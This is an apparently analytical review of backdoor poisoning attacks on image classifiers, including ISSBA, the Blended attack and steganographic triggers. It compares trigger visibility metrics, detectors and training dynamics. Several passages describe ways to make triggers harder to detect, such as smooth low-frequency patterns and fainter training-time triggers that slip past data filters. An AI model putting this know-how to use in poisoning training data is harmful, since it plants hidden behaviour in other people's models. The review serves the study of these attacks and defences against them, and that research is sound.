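Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) obtained much worse results with ISSBA in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, a later study that shares an author with the ISSBA paper. They poisoned 0.8% of a 100-class ImageNet subset (400 images) and got an ASR of 1.78% with ResNet-18 and 1.46% with VGG-16. On VGGFace2, another face collection, they poisoned 4% of the images of 20 people and got 8.75% and 9.15%. Clean accuracy also fell, by 7.55 points with ResNet-18 and 4.35 with VGG-16, which a victim might have noticed.

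Li and colleagues had passed 95% at a 2% poisoning rate, half the rate in this face test. The number of poisoned images explains part of the difference, since 2% of the MS-Celeb-1M training set is about 600 images, while 4% of this small collection is 320. This face test also used different faces and smaller images, at 128 pixels a side instead of 224. It is impossible to say which of these differences mattered most, but the percentage alone does not predict whether ISSBA will work.

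Zhu and colleagues then tested whether varying the trigger between images made the attack less effective. They took the residuals from three ISSBA images and used each one as a shared trigger, adding it unchanged to every poisoned image. All three shared triggers beat the original ISSBA at every poisoning rate they tried, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. The patterns all came from the same encoder, so ISSBA probably needs more poisoned data because it uses a new pattern for each image. They also proved, for a simplified mathematical model of training, that a shared trigger makes the network at least as confident in the target label as a sample-specific one does.

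Zhu and colleagues tried to remove ISSBA's other weakness, its wrong labels, by poisoning only images that already belonged to the target class. With 80% of that class poisoned, the attack success rate was 0.90%, and making the residuals eight times stronger raised it only to 1.48%. They argue that the network can already recognise the class from its real features, so training does little to make it learn a faint pattern. Too few poisoned images may also explain the failure, since 80% of the class is only 400 images, and ordinary ISSBA, which uses wrong labels, had also failed with that number.

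### An earlier way to hide text in a trigger

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) used steganography in a backdoor attack before ISSBA did. It used the most common hand-designed method, which overwrites the least significant bit of each colour value. For example, the value 138 is 10001010 in binary, and replacing the last digit with a 1 gives 139, a change too small to see.

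Their trigger was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits at eight bits per character. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. The text therefore fills the last bit of every value and the second-last bit of 928 of them, so no value can change by more than 3.

Networks were slow to learn such a faint trigger when the text was short. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, a text of 200 characters took 300 epochs of retraining, while one of 600 characters took 11. The attack made the network classify images of one chosen class as another, and the researchers measured the poisoning rate as a share of the chosen class. A rate of 4% gave an ASR of 96.6% on CIFAR-10, but reaching 95.11% on German traffic signs required a rate of 22%. On handwritten digits, the lowest ASR among the 90 pairs of classes was 68.22%.

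ISSBA's attacker leaves training to the victim, whereas Li, Xue and colleagues assume an attacker who retrains a finished model. In their digit experiment, they chose a small batch size and learning rate to help the model learn the bits. Their hand-made trigger is also fragile, because resizing or compressing an image recalculates its colour values and would scramble their last bits. A trained encoder does not have to rely on those bits. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier network whose designers added noise during training to avoid this fragility, which forced the network to spread the message over more of each value.

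### What "sample-specific" means

Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if the trigger $T(G(x))$ is different for every image, and they say the Blended attack does not meet this condition. But the definition does not say how to find the trigger in an image, and the classification depends on how this is done. For ISSBA, the trigger is the residual, the poisoned image minus the original. The same subtraction for the Blended attack gives $\alpha(k - x)$, which differs from one image to the next, so by this measure the Blended attack is sample-specific too. The same is true of hiding text in the last bits, because the values that have to change depend on the original bits, although the final bits are identical in every poisoned image. The Blended attack counts as having a shared trigger only because $T$ there means the picture $k$ that is blended in, whereas for ISSBA it means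 the resulting change to the image.

Another problem is that any difference, however small, satisfies the definition. Two patterns that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel count as different triggers. Patterns can also differ in every pixel and still share a texture, a tint or a regular spacing of fine lines. A network trained on thousands of such patterns can learn the shared feature and ignore the rest.

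Research on watermarks, hidden marks that show where an image came from, suggests what such a feature might look like. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) examined several systems that fit their marks to each image. Averaging 5,000 marked images revealed a repeating grid for one system, Stable Signature, and a greenish tint for another, RivaGAN. Subtracting these averages did not reliably defeat the watermark detectors, so the common pattern was only part of the signal. ISSBA's encoder is a different network, but it also writes one message in one learned style.

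### The swap test

A more informative test is whether a trigger works only on the image it was made for, a property Li and colleagues call exclusiveness. For each test image $x$, they randomly picked a second image $x'$, computed its residual and added that residual to $x$, so the classifier received $x + T(G(x'))$ instead of $x + T(G(x))$.

On ImageNet, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On MS-Celeb-1M, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%.

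For faces, then, the trigger meets the definition of sample-specific, but a defender who extracted one residual could paste it onto almost any other face and set off the backdoor, as with a Blended trigger. Li and colleagues suggest this is because most facial features are similar, which lets the learned trigger generalise better. They had aligned and cropped the faces, so eyes, mouths and cheeks fall in roughly the same places. An encoder that adapts its pattern to the image will probably produce similar patterns for similar images.

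The ImageNet score is low only by comparison. Without a backdoor, the classifier almost never gave the target label to images of other classes, so a success rate of nearly one in four means the residuals often carry a usable signal from one photograph to another. Part of the drop may also come from the receiving photograph. A pattern fitted to a smooth sky can get lost in the texture of grass, even if the classifier would recognise it elsewhere. Li and colleagues left the gap between the two collections' scores for future work.

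### New encoders, new images and new victims

In the main experiments, the attacker trained the encoder on a clean copy of the victim's training data, which many real attackers would not have. To test the attack without that data, Li and colleagues swapped the encoders. The attack on the ImageNet classifier had an ASR of 99.4% with the encoder trained on faces, compared with 99.5% before the swap. The attack on the face classifier reached 99.5% with the encoder trained on ImageNet, though clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.6%. An attacker can therefore train one encoder on any suitable collection and reuse it, as long as the images are the same size.

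The researchers also tested the backdoored classifiers on images unlike anything in the training data. They ran 1,000 everyday photographs from the Microsoft COCO collection and 1,000 images of random noise through the encoder first. On both sets, the ASR was 100% for the ImageNet classifier and 99.9% for the face classifier. Because random noise contains no dog or face for a pattern to fit, this suggests that the classifiers had learned something that the encoder adds to every image, whatever the image shows.

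The noise result would be stronger if Li and colleagues had reported how the classifiers labelled the same images before encoding. A classifier that has learned to associate a noise-like pattern with the target label might also give that label to plain noise, and the score would then be little evidence of the trigger's effect. This is less of a concern with everyday photographs.

Other researchers have since used learned steganography against different targets. Wei and colleagues extracted 89 models from 38,387 Android apps and used such triggers to retrain the models they understood well enough. The average ASR was 12.5% higher than that of DeepPayload, an earlier attack that adds a separate trigger detector to the model. Wang and colleagues attacked networks that learn image features without labels and that other people then use to build classifiers. In one test, a classifier built for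 another data set inherited the backdoor, which worked 96.57% of the time. Both studies confirm that networks can learn this kind of trigger, but because the attacker retrains the model, they don't test ISSBA's premise that poisoned data alone is enough.

### Making a trigger work on only one image

A stricter definition already existed when Li and colleagues wrote theirs. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, required two things of a trigger generator $g$. The triggers must differ by an amount in proportion to the difference between the images, which rules out the single-pixel loophole:

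$$\frac{\|g(x_j) - g(x_i)\|}{\|x_j - x_i\|} > \epsilon \quad \text{for some fixed } \epsilon > 0$$

And a trigger made for one image must not work on another. If $\mathcal{B}(x_j, g(x_i))$ is image $x_j$ with the trigger made for $x_i$, the classifier still has to give $x_j$ its correct label $y_j$:

$$f(\mathcal{B}(x_j, g(x_i))) = y_j \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

Nguyen and Tran built both requirements into training. They trained the generator and the classifier together and added a loss that grows when two images get similar triggers. They write that without this loss, the generator produces the same trigger for every image. In about 10% of cases, they gave an image its own trigger and the target label. In another 10%, they gave it a different image's trigger and the correct label, so that the classifier learned to ignore mismatched triggers.

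These triggers worked almost exclusively on the images they were made for. With another image's trigger, the classifier still correctly labeled 88.16% of CIFAR-10 images, 95.25% of handwritten digits and 96.80% of traffic signs, while the ASR with the right trigger was above 99% on all three. On CIFAR-10, a swapped trigger could therefore have produced the target label for at most about 12% of images, and some of those were probably ordinary mistakes. ISSBA's triggers were far less exclusive on faces, where swapped triggers had an ASR of 98.1%.

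Nguyen and Tran's attacker must control training and hand over a finished model, and the trigger generator is specific to that classifier. ISSBA's encoder is trained before the victim chooses a network. In principle, an attacker who can only poison data could also add images with mismatched triggers and correct labels, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, criticised ISSBA for its low exclusiveness and obtained much lower swap scores without controlling training. They first add a visible pattern to a photograph, such as dark red lines along the edges of objects. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore the original photograph, then removes the pattern but leaves faint traces, which are the trigger. A trigger from another image worked in at most 0.24% of cases on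 ImageNet and 1.52% on MS-Celeb-1M. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, the ASR with the image's own trigger was still about 94% or higher on ImageNet and above 99% on MS-Celeb-1M.

The triggers could still have something in common even if the score is near zero. An autoencoder redraws the whole image and probably loses a little fine detail each time. If the classifier has learned to react to the missing detail, every poisoned image shares that feature. The swap would still fail, because adding one image's residual to another does not remove the second image's detail.

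## How visible the triggers are, and how that is controlled and measured

In the Blended attack, the attacker controls how visible the trigger is by choosing the blend ratio α and the picture to blend in. Halving α halves the change to each pixel. At the same α, a picture closer to the photographs in colour and brightness changes them less. Noise is harder to notice than a cartoon, even when both change the photographs by the same amount.

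ISSBA has no such setting. Li and colleagues chose the weights of the encoder's four losses before training it. Those weights determine how much each kind of error counts, but they don't fix the size of the changes to the image. A higher weight on image changes should give a fainter pattern, but the attacker learns how faint only after hours of training. The attacker can also use a cruder control and multiply the finished residual by a constant, as Zhu and colleagues did when they made it eight times stronger.

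### Four measures of a change

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE). To get the MSE, one subtracts the original image from the altered one, squares the difference in each colour value and averages the squares over the whole image. For values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a smaller change. The square root of the MSE, called the root mean square (RMS) change, is easier to picture. An RMS change of 25.5 levels gives 20 dB, and one of 2.55 levels gives 40 dB. Halving every change adds about 6 dB.

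The maximum pixel change, written $\ell^\infty$, is the largest change in any single colour value. It is the same whether one value changes by that much or all of them do.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images block by block and averages the results. For a block $x$ of the original and the matching block $y$ of the altered image, *3S-Attack* (2025), which describes another invisible backdoor attack, gives a formula that works out as the product of two factors, one for brightness and one for pattern:

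$$\text{SSIM} = \left(1 - \frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{C_1+\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\right) \times \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2+\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

Here μ is a block's average brightness, σ² is the variance (how much brightness varies within the block), and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two blocks get lighter and darker in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

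SSIM and PSNR can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Suppose the attacker blends a picture with a standard deviation of 60 levels into two blocks of a photograph at α = 0.2. One block is smooth skin, with a standard deviation of 5, and the other is hair, with a standard deviation of 50. If the average brightness is the same everywhere and the picture is uncorrelated with the photograph, the RMS change is about 12 levels in the skin and 16 in the hair. PSNR is better for the skin, at 26.5 dB against 24.3 dB, but with the usual value of $C_2$, SSIM is 0.40 for the skin and 0.94 for the hair. SSIM is closer to what a viewer would notice, because a faint outline is easier to see on a plain surface than in texture.

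LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a trained image-recognition network computes from the two images. It is 0 for identical images and rises as they diverge. Scores depend on the network, so those from Li, Xue and colleagues, who used VGG, are not on the same scale as those from Abad and colleagues, who used AlexNet. ISSBA's encoder is also trained to keep LPIPS low, so a good LPIPS score for ISSBA partly reflects that training.

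There is no agreed threshold for "invisible" on any of these measures. Abad and colleagues, for example, call the SSIM scores of the BadNets and Blended triggers high because they are above 0.49.

### Why ISSBA scores worse than a faint square

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues reported PSNR and maximum change for three attacks. The table gives their ImageNet results, plus two columns of RMS changes calculated from the PSNR.

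| Attack | PSNR | Maximum change | RMS change, whole image | RMS change, where the trigger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.6 dB | 236 | 13 | 149 |
| Blended (small square) | 45.8 dB | 23 | 1.3 | 15 |
| ISSBA | 27.2 dB | 83 | 11 | 11 |

By both measures, ISSBA changes the image far more than Blended does. Its PSNR is only slightly better than that of BadNets' opaque square. ISSBA also had a much lower PSNR than Blended on faces, at 28.7 dB compared with 45.7 dB.

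The explanation is the area that each trigger covers. The Blended trigger in this comparison was a 20 by 20 pixel square at 10% opacity, which covers 400 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 0.8%. A PSNR of 45.8 dB corresponds to an MSE of 1.7. All of that error comes from the square, so the MSE inside it is about 1.7/0.008, or 214, which is a root-mean-square change of about 15 levels. ISSBA's MSE of 124 is spread over the whole image and corresponds to a change of about 11 levels. The square therefore changes its pixels more than ISSBA does, but the other 99.2% of the image is unchanged, which lowers the average error. These are estimates, because Li and colleagues averaged the PSNR over many images.

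BadNets used the same square at full opacity, so its changes should be ten times as large and its PSNR 20 dB lower. The reported gap of 20.2 dB is consistent with this arithmetic.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ISSBA comes second on both measures. They argue that its images still look natural, whereas the Blended square is "quite obvious", especially on a dark background. A white square does change dark pixels most, and it has straight edges. Their evidence is sample images, not a test on viewers. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), a study of attacks on event cameras, points out the general weakness of MSE: the score is the same whether a given amount of change is scattered over the image or concentrated in one conspicuous spot.

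Most of ISSBA's trigger pattern is very faint, although the maximum change is 83 levels, about a third of the full range. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, measured how the changes are distributed, using the published code on images of 128 by 128 pixels. On German traffic signs, 9% of the values did not change, about half changed by 3 levels or fewer, and 39% changed by 5 or more. The average change was 5.0 levels on the signs and 5.8 on faces. A minority of larger changes therefore accounts for much of the MSE.

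Two triggers can also have almost the same PSNR and look quite different. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) scored ten attacks on four image datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the BadNets patch scored 26.5 dB and WaNet, an attack that slightly bends the image, scored 26.6 dB. Their LPIPS scores were also close (0.042 and 0.040), and the patch did better on SSIM. Only the maximum change clearly separated them, at 73% of the full range for the patch and 35% for WaNet.

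### Blending a picture over the whole image

The score of 45.8 dB applies only to a small, faint square. The version that Chen and colleagues introduced covers the whole image, and its PSNR is easy to estimate. If the RMS difference between the trigger picture and the photograph is $d$ levels, blending changes the photograph by α$d$, so

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\alpha d}$$

The table assumes a difference of 100 levels.

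| Blend ratio α | Largest possible change | RMS change | Estimated PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1 | 48 dB |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 2 | 42 dB |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 5 | 34 dB |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 10 | 28 dB |
| 0.2 | 51 | 20 | 22 dB |
| 0.4 | 102 | 40 | 16 dB |

For the Blended attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 20.0 to 21.0 dB on the four collections, close to the estimate for α = 0.2. The maximum change was 19% to 20% of the full range, which is what a ratio of 0.2 would produce. If that was the ratio, the RMS difference between the picture and the photographs was about 115 to 130 levels, somewhat more than the value used in the table.

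A full-size picture blended at α = 0.2 changes an image about twice as much as ISSBA does. The two are roughly equal at α = 0.1. At α = 0.02, the lowest ratio Chen and colleagues used for training images, Blended changes the image about a fifth as much. Which attack is fainter depends on the blend ratio, although equal PSNR would not make them equally easy to see.

The measurements by Tajalli and colleagues also show that a single score is a poor measure of visibility. The table compares Blended with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs.

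| | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Maximum change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 dB | 0.956 | 0.004 | 81% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 21.0 dB | 0.784 | 0.048 | 19% |
| BadNets, Imagenette | 26.0 dB | 0.981 | 0.015 | 88% |
| Blended, Imagenette | 20.0 dB | 0.697 | 0.203 | 20% |

The opaque patch scores as the less visible trigger on three of the four measures, but a paper that reported only the maximum change would conclude that it is the more visible one. LPIPS for Blended is four times as high on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10, although PSNR is nearly the same, so LPIPS scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

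*IU* (2026), which describes an attack with many target labels, gives a rough guide to how PSNR relates to appearance. An earlier attack's triggers, at about 19 dB, were "visibly intrusive". The new triggers were only slightly visible at 28 dB and still worked well, but the attack success rate fell at 32 and 34 dB. Here too, the measures gave conflicting results. At 26 and 28 dB, the new triggers scored no better than the earlier ones on SSIM and LPIPS, although their PSNR was at least 7 dB higher.

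### Is the Blended attack invisible?

Wu and colleagues list Blended as invisible in BackdoorBench. Li and colleagues introduce it as the typical invisible attack but later in the same paper call its trigger obvious. These descriptions conflict partly because the name covers different attacks, including a full-size cartoon blended at 0.2, the same cartoon at 0.02 and a small square at 0.1. A paper may also be describing either the images used for training or the ones with a stronger trigger submitted later. Blended attacks are also often classed as invisible because blending is a way of hiding a trigger, not because a test showed that the trigger was hard to see.

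Wu and colleagues ran a separate study of stealth, using SSIM and six other scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares one set of images with another, and BRISQUE rates a single image for distortion without needing the original. CLIP, a network trained on images and text, provided the other four, which rated quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. For most attacks, poisoned and clean images scored about the same, and Wu and colleagues concluded that most attacks are stealthy. The main exceptions were the Input-aware attack, whose triggers are often plainly visible, and the LF attack, which had a large FID.

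FID is a doubtful measure of trigger visibility as Wu and colleagues used it, because they compared poisoned images with clean images of the target class. If the target is "aeroplane", dogs and cars that carry a trigger are compared with clean aeroplanes, so part of the distance comes from their different subjects.

People were far better at spotting Blended images than these scores suggest. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) took 25 photographs of traffic signs and, for each attack they were comparing, mixed the originals with altered copies. They explained to forty people how the attacks worked, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack.

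The participants mistook only 1.4% of the Blended images for genuine ones (about 14 of 1,000 answers), compared with 8.7% of the images with an opaque patch and 38.6% of WaNet's warped images. Guessing would give 50%. Participants also wrongly rejected 10.1% of the genuine images in the Blended test, so a tendency to call images fake explains only a little of their success.

This test made the triggers easier to spot than an ordinary review of training data would. The participants knew what to look for, and half of the images were altered. Traffic signs also have large areas of plain colour, where an overlay is most visible. A lower blend ratio would presumably have fooled more people. Nguyen and Tran were also testing attacks that competed with their own.

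In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) class Blended as not visible, but object to the usual definition of stealth as a small difference from the original, because a reviewer never sees the original next to the poisoned image. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need that comparison, so they cannot measure how odd an image looks on its own. A slightly bent traffic sign may differ from the original in thousands of pixels and still look like a normal sign, while a sign with a cartoon cat's outline on it looks odd. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a visible but natural object, such as a red flower beside a dog, can be a stealthier trigger than a faint overlay.

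Nguyen and Tran did not include ISSBA in their test, so the evidence that people overlook its pattern rests mainly on researchers' own judgement of sample images. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that people notice a Blended picture.

### What a machine can see

A change that people miss may be easy for software to find. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) analysed triggers with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. In ordinary photographs most of the energy is in the coarse patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels differ more, which adds energy to the fine patterns. Zeng and colleagues found this kind of extra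 energy in every attack they examined.

They then trained a network to recognise the traces, using the transforms of clean images and of images they had altered with white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows, or a faint copy of another image. The training data included none of the real triggers. The table compares how this network and one that worked directly on the pixels did on images with the Hello Kitty trigger. The false-alarm rates follow from the reported accuracy, since half of the test images were clean.

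| Images | Blended images found, using frequencies | False alarms, using frequencies | Blended images found, using pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| German traffic signs | 99.4% | 12.1% | 69.9% |
| PubFig faces | 100% | 1.4% | 91.8% |

The pixel-based result on faces looks good only because that network also flagged about two thirds of the clean images.

The frequency detector had an advantage against Blended because one of its five kinds of training example was a faint blend of two images. It also needed to train on clean images similar to those it would later check. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on German traffic signs, it found 96.2% of the Blended images but wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Further training on 200 images, half of them clean traffic signs and half altered copies, reduced the false alarms to about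 17%, but the detector then found only 45.7% of the Blended images. The same kind of adjustment worked much better on Chinese traffic signs, where a detector first trained on both CIFAR-10 and the German signs found 98.5% of the Blended images, though it still flagged about 29% of the clean ones.

An attacker can also design a trigger without fine detail. Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth pattern that had a 97.25% success rate on CIFAR-10 and no visible excess of high frequencies. Blurring ordinary triggers was less effective, with an average success rate of 75.54%.

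Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on ISSBA, but Zhong and colleagues later did. It was 94.8% accurate on traffic signs and 85.3% accurate on faces, compared with 50% for guessing. So although ISSBA's pattern is hard for people to see, it usually leaves a statistical trace.

Zhong and colleagues' own attack shows that even very small changes can leave a detectable trace. It never alters a colour value by more than 1 level. When it altered 0.7% of the values on traffic signs and 2.1% on faces, the detector did no better than guessing. When they removed the limit on the number of altered values, about half of them changed, and the detector recognised the altered images with more than 90% accuracy. Changing half the values by 1 level gives a PSNR of about 51 dB, higher than any in the ISSBA paper.

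A trigger that is faint in the image may still stand out inside the trained network. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) compared image-similarity scores with a measure of how differently a network processes triggered and clean data. By that measure, FTrojan was the most conspicuous attack, despite a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of 1.00, and the plainly visible BadNets patch was among the least conspicuous. Using other measures, Tajalli and colleagues also found that attacks that leave little trace in the image often leave a clear one in the network. They recommend against judging stealth by any single score.

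### Different strengths in training and in use

An attack may have two levels of visibility, because the trigger can be fainter in training than in use. For Adap-Blend, a variant of Blended that uses a weaker trigger in training, Tajalli and colleagues measured 26.4 dB on the training images and 20.9 dB on the test images of CIFAR-10. A single figure is therefore incomplete if the paper doesn't specify whether it describes the training or test images.

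Chen and colleagues had already found that the Blended attack succeeds more often when the trigger is stronger at test time. Wu and colleagues tested this more systematically on CIFAR-10, combining five training ratios (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4) with the same five ratios at test time. By the estimate above, these run from about 48 dB (practically invisible) to 16 dB (unmistakable). Once the ratio passed a threshold, which was about 0.05 when 5% of the data was poisoned, raising the test-time ratio made the backdoor more likely to activate. Networks that learned the backdoor from a faint trigger responded to a wider range of strengths than those trained on a strong one. Higher poisoning rates widened the range further.

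*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to seven attacks and four image datasets. The Blended tests used both Hello Kitty and noise triggers, at opacities from 0.01 to 0.3. If the trigger was too faint in training, the network did not learn it. Above that level, a network trained on a faint trigger also responded to stronger ones, often as well as a network trained on the stronger trigger. But a network trained on a strong trigger often failed to respond to a faint one. For any fixed trigger strength at inference, the success rate therefore rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger, peaking roughly where the two strengths matched.

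Clean accuracy tended to be lower when the training triggers were faint, as Chen and colleagues had also found, but the drop stayed below 2%.

Lin and colleagues also found that a network can learn to respond to both faint and strong versions of the same trigger if the poisoned images mix opacities. They used BadNets' white square on CIFAR-10, poisoned 10% of the data, and recorded each network's lowest success rate across several test opacities. For networks trained with a single opacity, this lowest rate was at most 10.61%, about chance for ten classes. When half of the poisoned images had an opacity of 0.7 and half 0.1, it was 92.77%. The paper's abstract attributes this result to a mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but its table gives only 66.98% for that pair.

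The same pattern appeared with physical triggers. Lin and colleagues imitated the Blended attack with translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities, and tested the resulting photographs on networks trained on digital triggers. The attack worked only when the trigger was stronger in the photograph than in training, and even then it worked less often than with digital images.

Printing an image and photographing the print makes faint triggers much less effective. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this with attacks that poisoned 5% of the training data. On photographs of dogs, the success rate of Blended fell from 97.3% to 26.2%, and that of ISSBA fell from 99.4% to zero. On photographs of food, Blended fell from 93.5% to 33.3% and ISSBA from 96.1% to 6.7%. The percentages suggest that each test used only a few dozen prints, but the drops are too large to be chance. The drops for ISSBA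 are surprising because its encoder follows the design of StegaStamp, which was built to hide messages that survive printing. The classifier may have learned to rely on fine details that aren't needed to recover the message.

The mismatch in strength also affects detection. Lin and colleagues found that training with a fainter trigger makes poisoned samples harder to filter out of a data set, and that using a somewhat weaker trigger during the attack can get past checks on incoming images while still activating the backdoor. But in their tests with a patch trigger, defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network generally worked better when the training trigger was weak, because such a backdoor responds to a wider range of inputs.

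## How a network learns the trigger during training

A network can learn a pattern as faint as ISSBA's, or a cartoon blended in at α = 0.02, because the pattern helps it predict the labels in its training data.

### The trigger is the best clue to the target label

In the toy example from CIFAR-10, about 56 of the 500 triggered images labelled "aeroplane" show dogs. That is only about 1% of the dogs in the training set, so looking like a dog is very weak evidence for the label "aeroplane". The trigger is perfect evidence, because every image that contains it has that label. A network could also memorise the 500 images one by one, but the single rule that the trigger means "aeroplane" covers them all.

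If this explanation is right, the trigger should matter less when the training data contain no similar images without it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tested this on handwritten digits. They took a small network that could already read digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Every 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning data had the patch, so either the digit's shape or the patch could account for the label 7.

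The network learned little about the patch itself. When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 9,000 extra clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, keeping the number of poisoned images and training steps the same. The share labelled as 7 rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the share from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast provided by the clean 0s to 4s, not from the amount of clean data.

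In the Blended attack and ISSBA, the victim's own clean images provide this contrast, since most images of each class have no trigger.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple regression model of the effect. They built it for language models, where they found the same pattern. The strength of the response to the trigger alone, from 0 to 1, is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values works like $a$ extra examples with only the ordinary features and $c$ with only the trigger, none of which show the attacker's behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the response is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76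 after adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The model is only a hypothesis, and it does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean ones.

### Why the updates from poisoned images add up

Training proceeds in small batches of images. For each image, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights the opposite way. For the scores $z$ that the network's last layer gives the classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

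$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - e_y$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the image's label and 0 for every other class. Each poisoned image therefore pushes the target label's score up. If the trigger also produces similar responses in the earlier layers, the poisoned images change many of the same weights in the same direction. Clean images push up ten different scores on the basis of very varied content, and many of their changes cancel out. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, make this argument and approximate the total gradient of the poisoned images as their number times one common vector.

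In an idealised calculation, the poisoned tenth of a batch can outweigh the rest if its gradients agree. Suppose each image's gradient has length 1 and a batch of 128 images contains 13 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 10%. If the 13 poisoned gradients point in exactly the same direction, their sum has length 13. If the 115 clean gradients point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of only about √115, or 11. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the batch has about one poisoned image, whose gradient has length 1, while the clean gradients still sum to a length of about 11. Real gradients are neither perfectly aligned nor unrelated, so these numbers exaggerate the contrast.

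### Measurements under the Blended attack

Wu and colleagues looked for these effects in PreAct-ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. They ran one series of Blended attacks with α fixed at 0.2 and different poisoning rates, and another with the rate fixed at 10% and different values of α. They tracked four measures separately for poisoned and clean training images.

| Measure | Definition | Poisoned images compared with clean ones | Effect of a higher poisoning rate or α |
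|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Average loss in each epoch | Falls sooner in most settings | Falls faster |
| Forgetting ratio | Share of images that the network gets right in one epoch and wrong in the next | Lower only if the rate and α are both high enough | Falls |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | For each weight, the squared mean of its gradient across images, divided by the variance; then averaged over all weights | Much higher, especially in early epochs | Gap present at every value tested |
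| Gradient norm | Average length of the gradient | Much larger, especially in early epochs | Gap present at every value tested |

The network gets a poisoned image right when it gives the target label. A low forgetting ratio therefore means that the network keeps the backdoor once it has learned it. A high signal-to-noise ratio means that different images change a weight in largely the same way.

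The measures also show why a low poisoning rate slows learning. At 0.1%, only 50 of the 50,000 training images carry the trigger, so with batches of 128 the network sees one about every eight steps. Wu and colleagues found that these images still had large gradients that pointed in similar directions, but there were too few of them to dominate training.

The comparison does not separate the effect of the trigger from that of the shared label, because the poisoned images all have one label while the clean images have ten. Even without a trigger, the gradients from dogs and cars labelled "aeroplane" would probably agree more than those from clean images, and the wrong labels would make them large early in training. Comparing the poisoned images with mislabelled images that had no trigger would show how much the trigger adds.

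Wu and colleagues plotted loss curves for BadNets, Blended and SIG (which overlays a faint wave pattern), but not for ISSBA. They calculated the other three measures only for Blended.

### A backdoor can also be learned late

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reported the early fall in loss before BackdoorBench did. In all nine attacks it tested, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG, FC and LBA. But some individual poisoned images kept a high loss, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that some clean images end up with a loss as low as that of poisoned ones.

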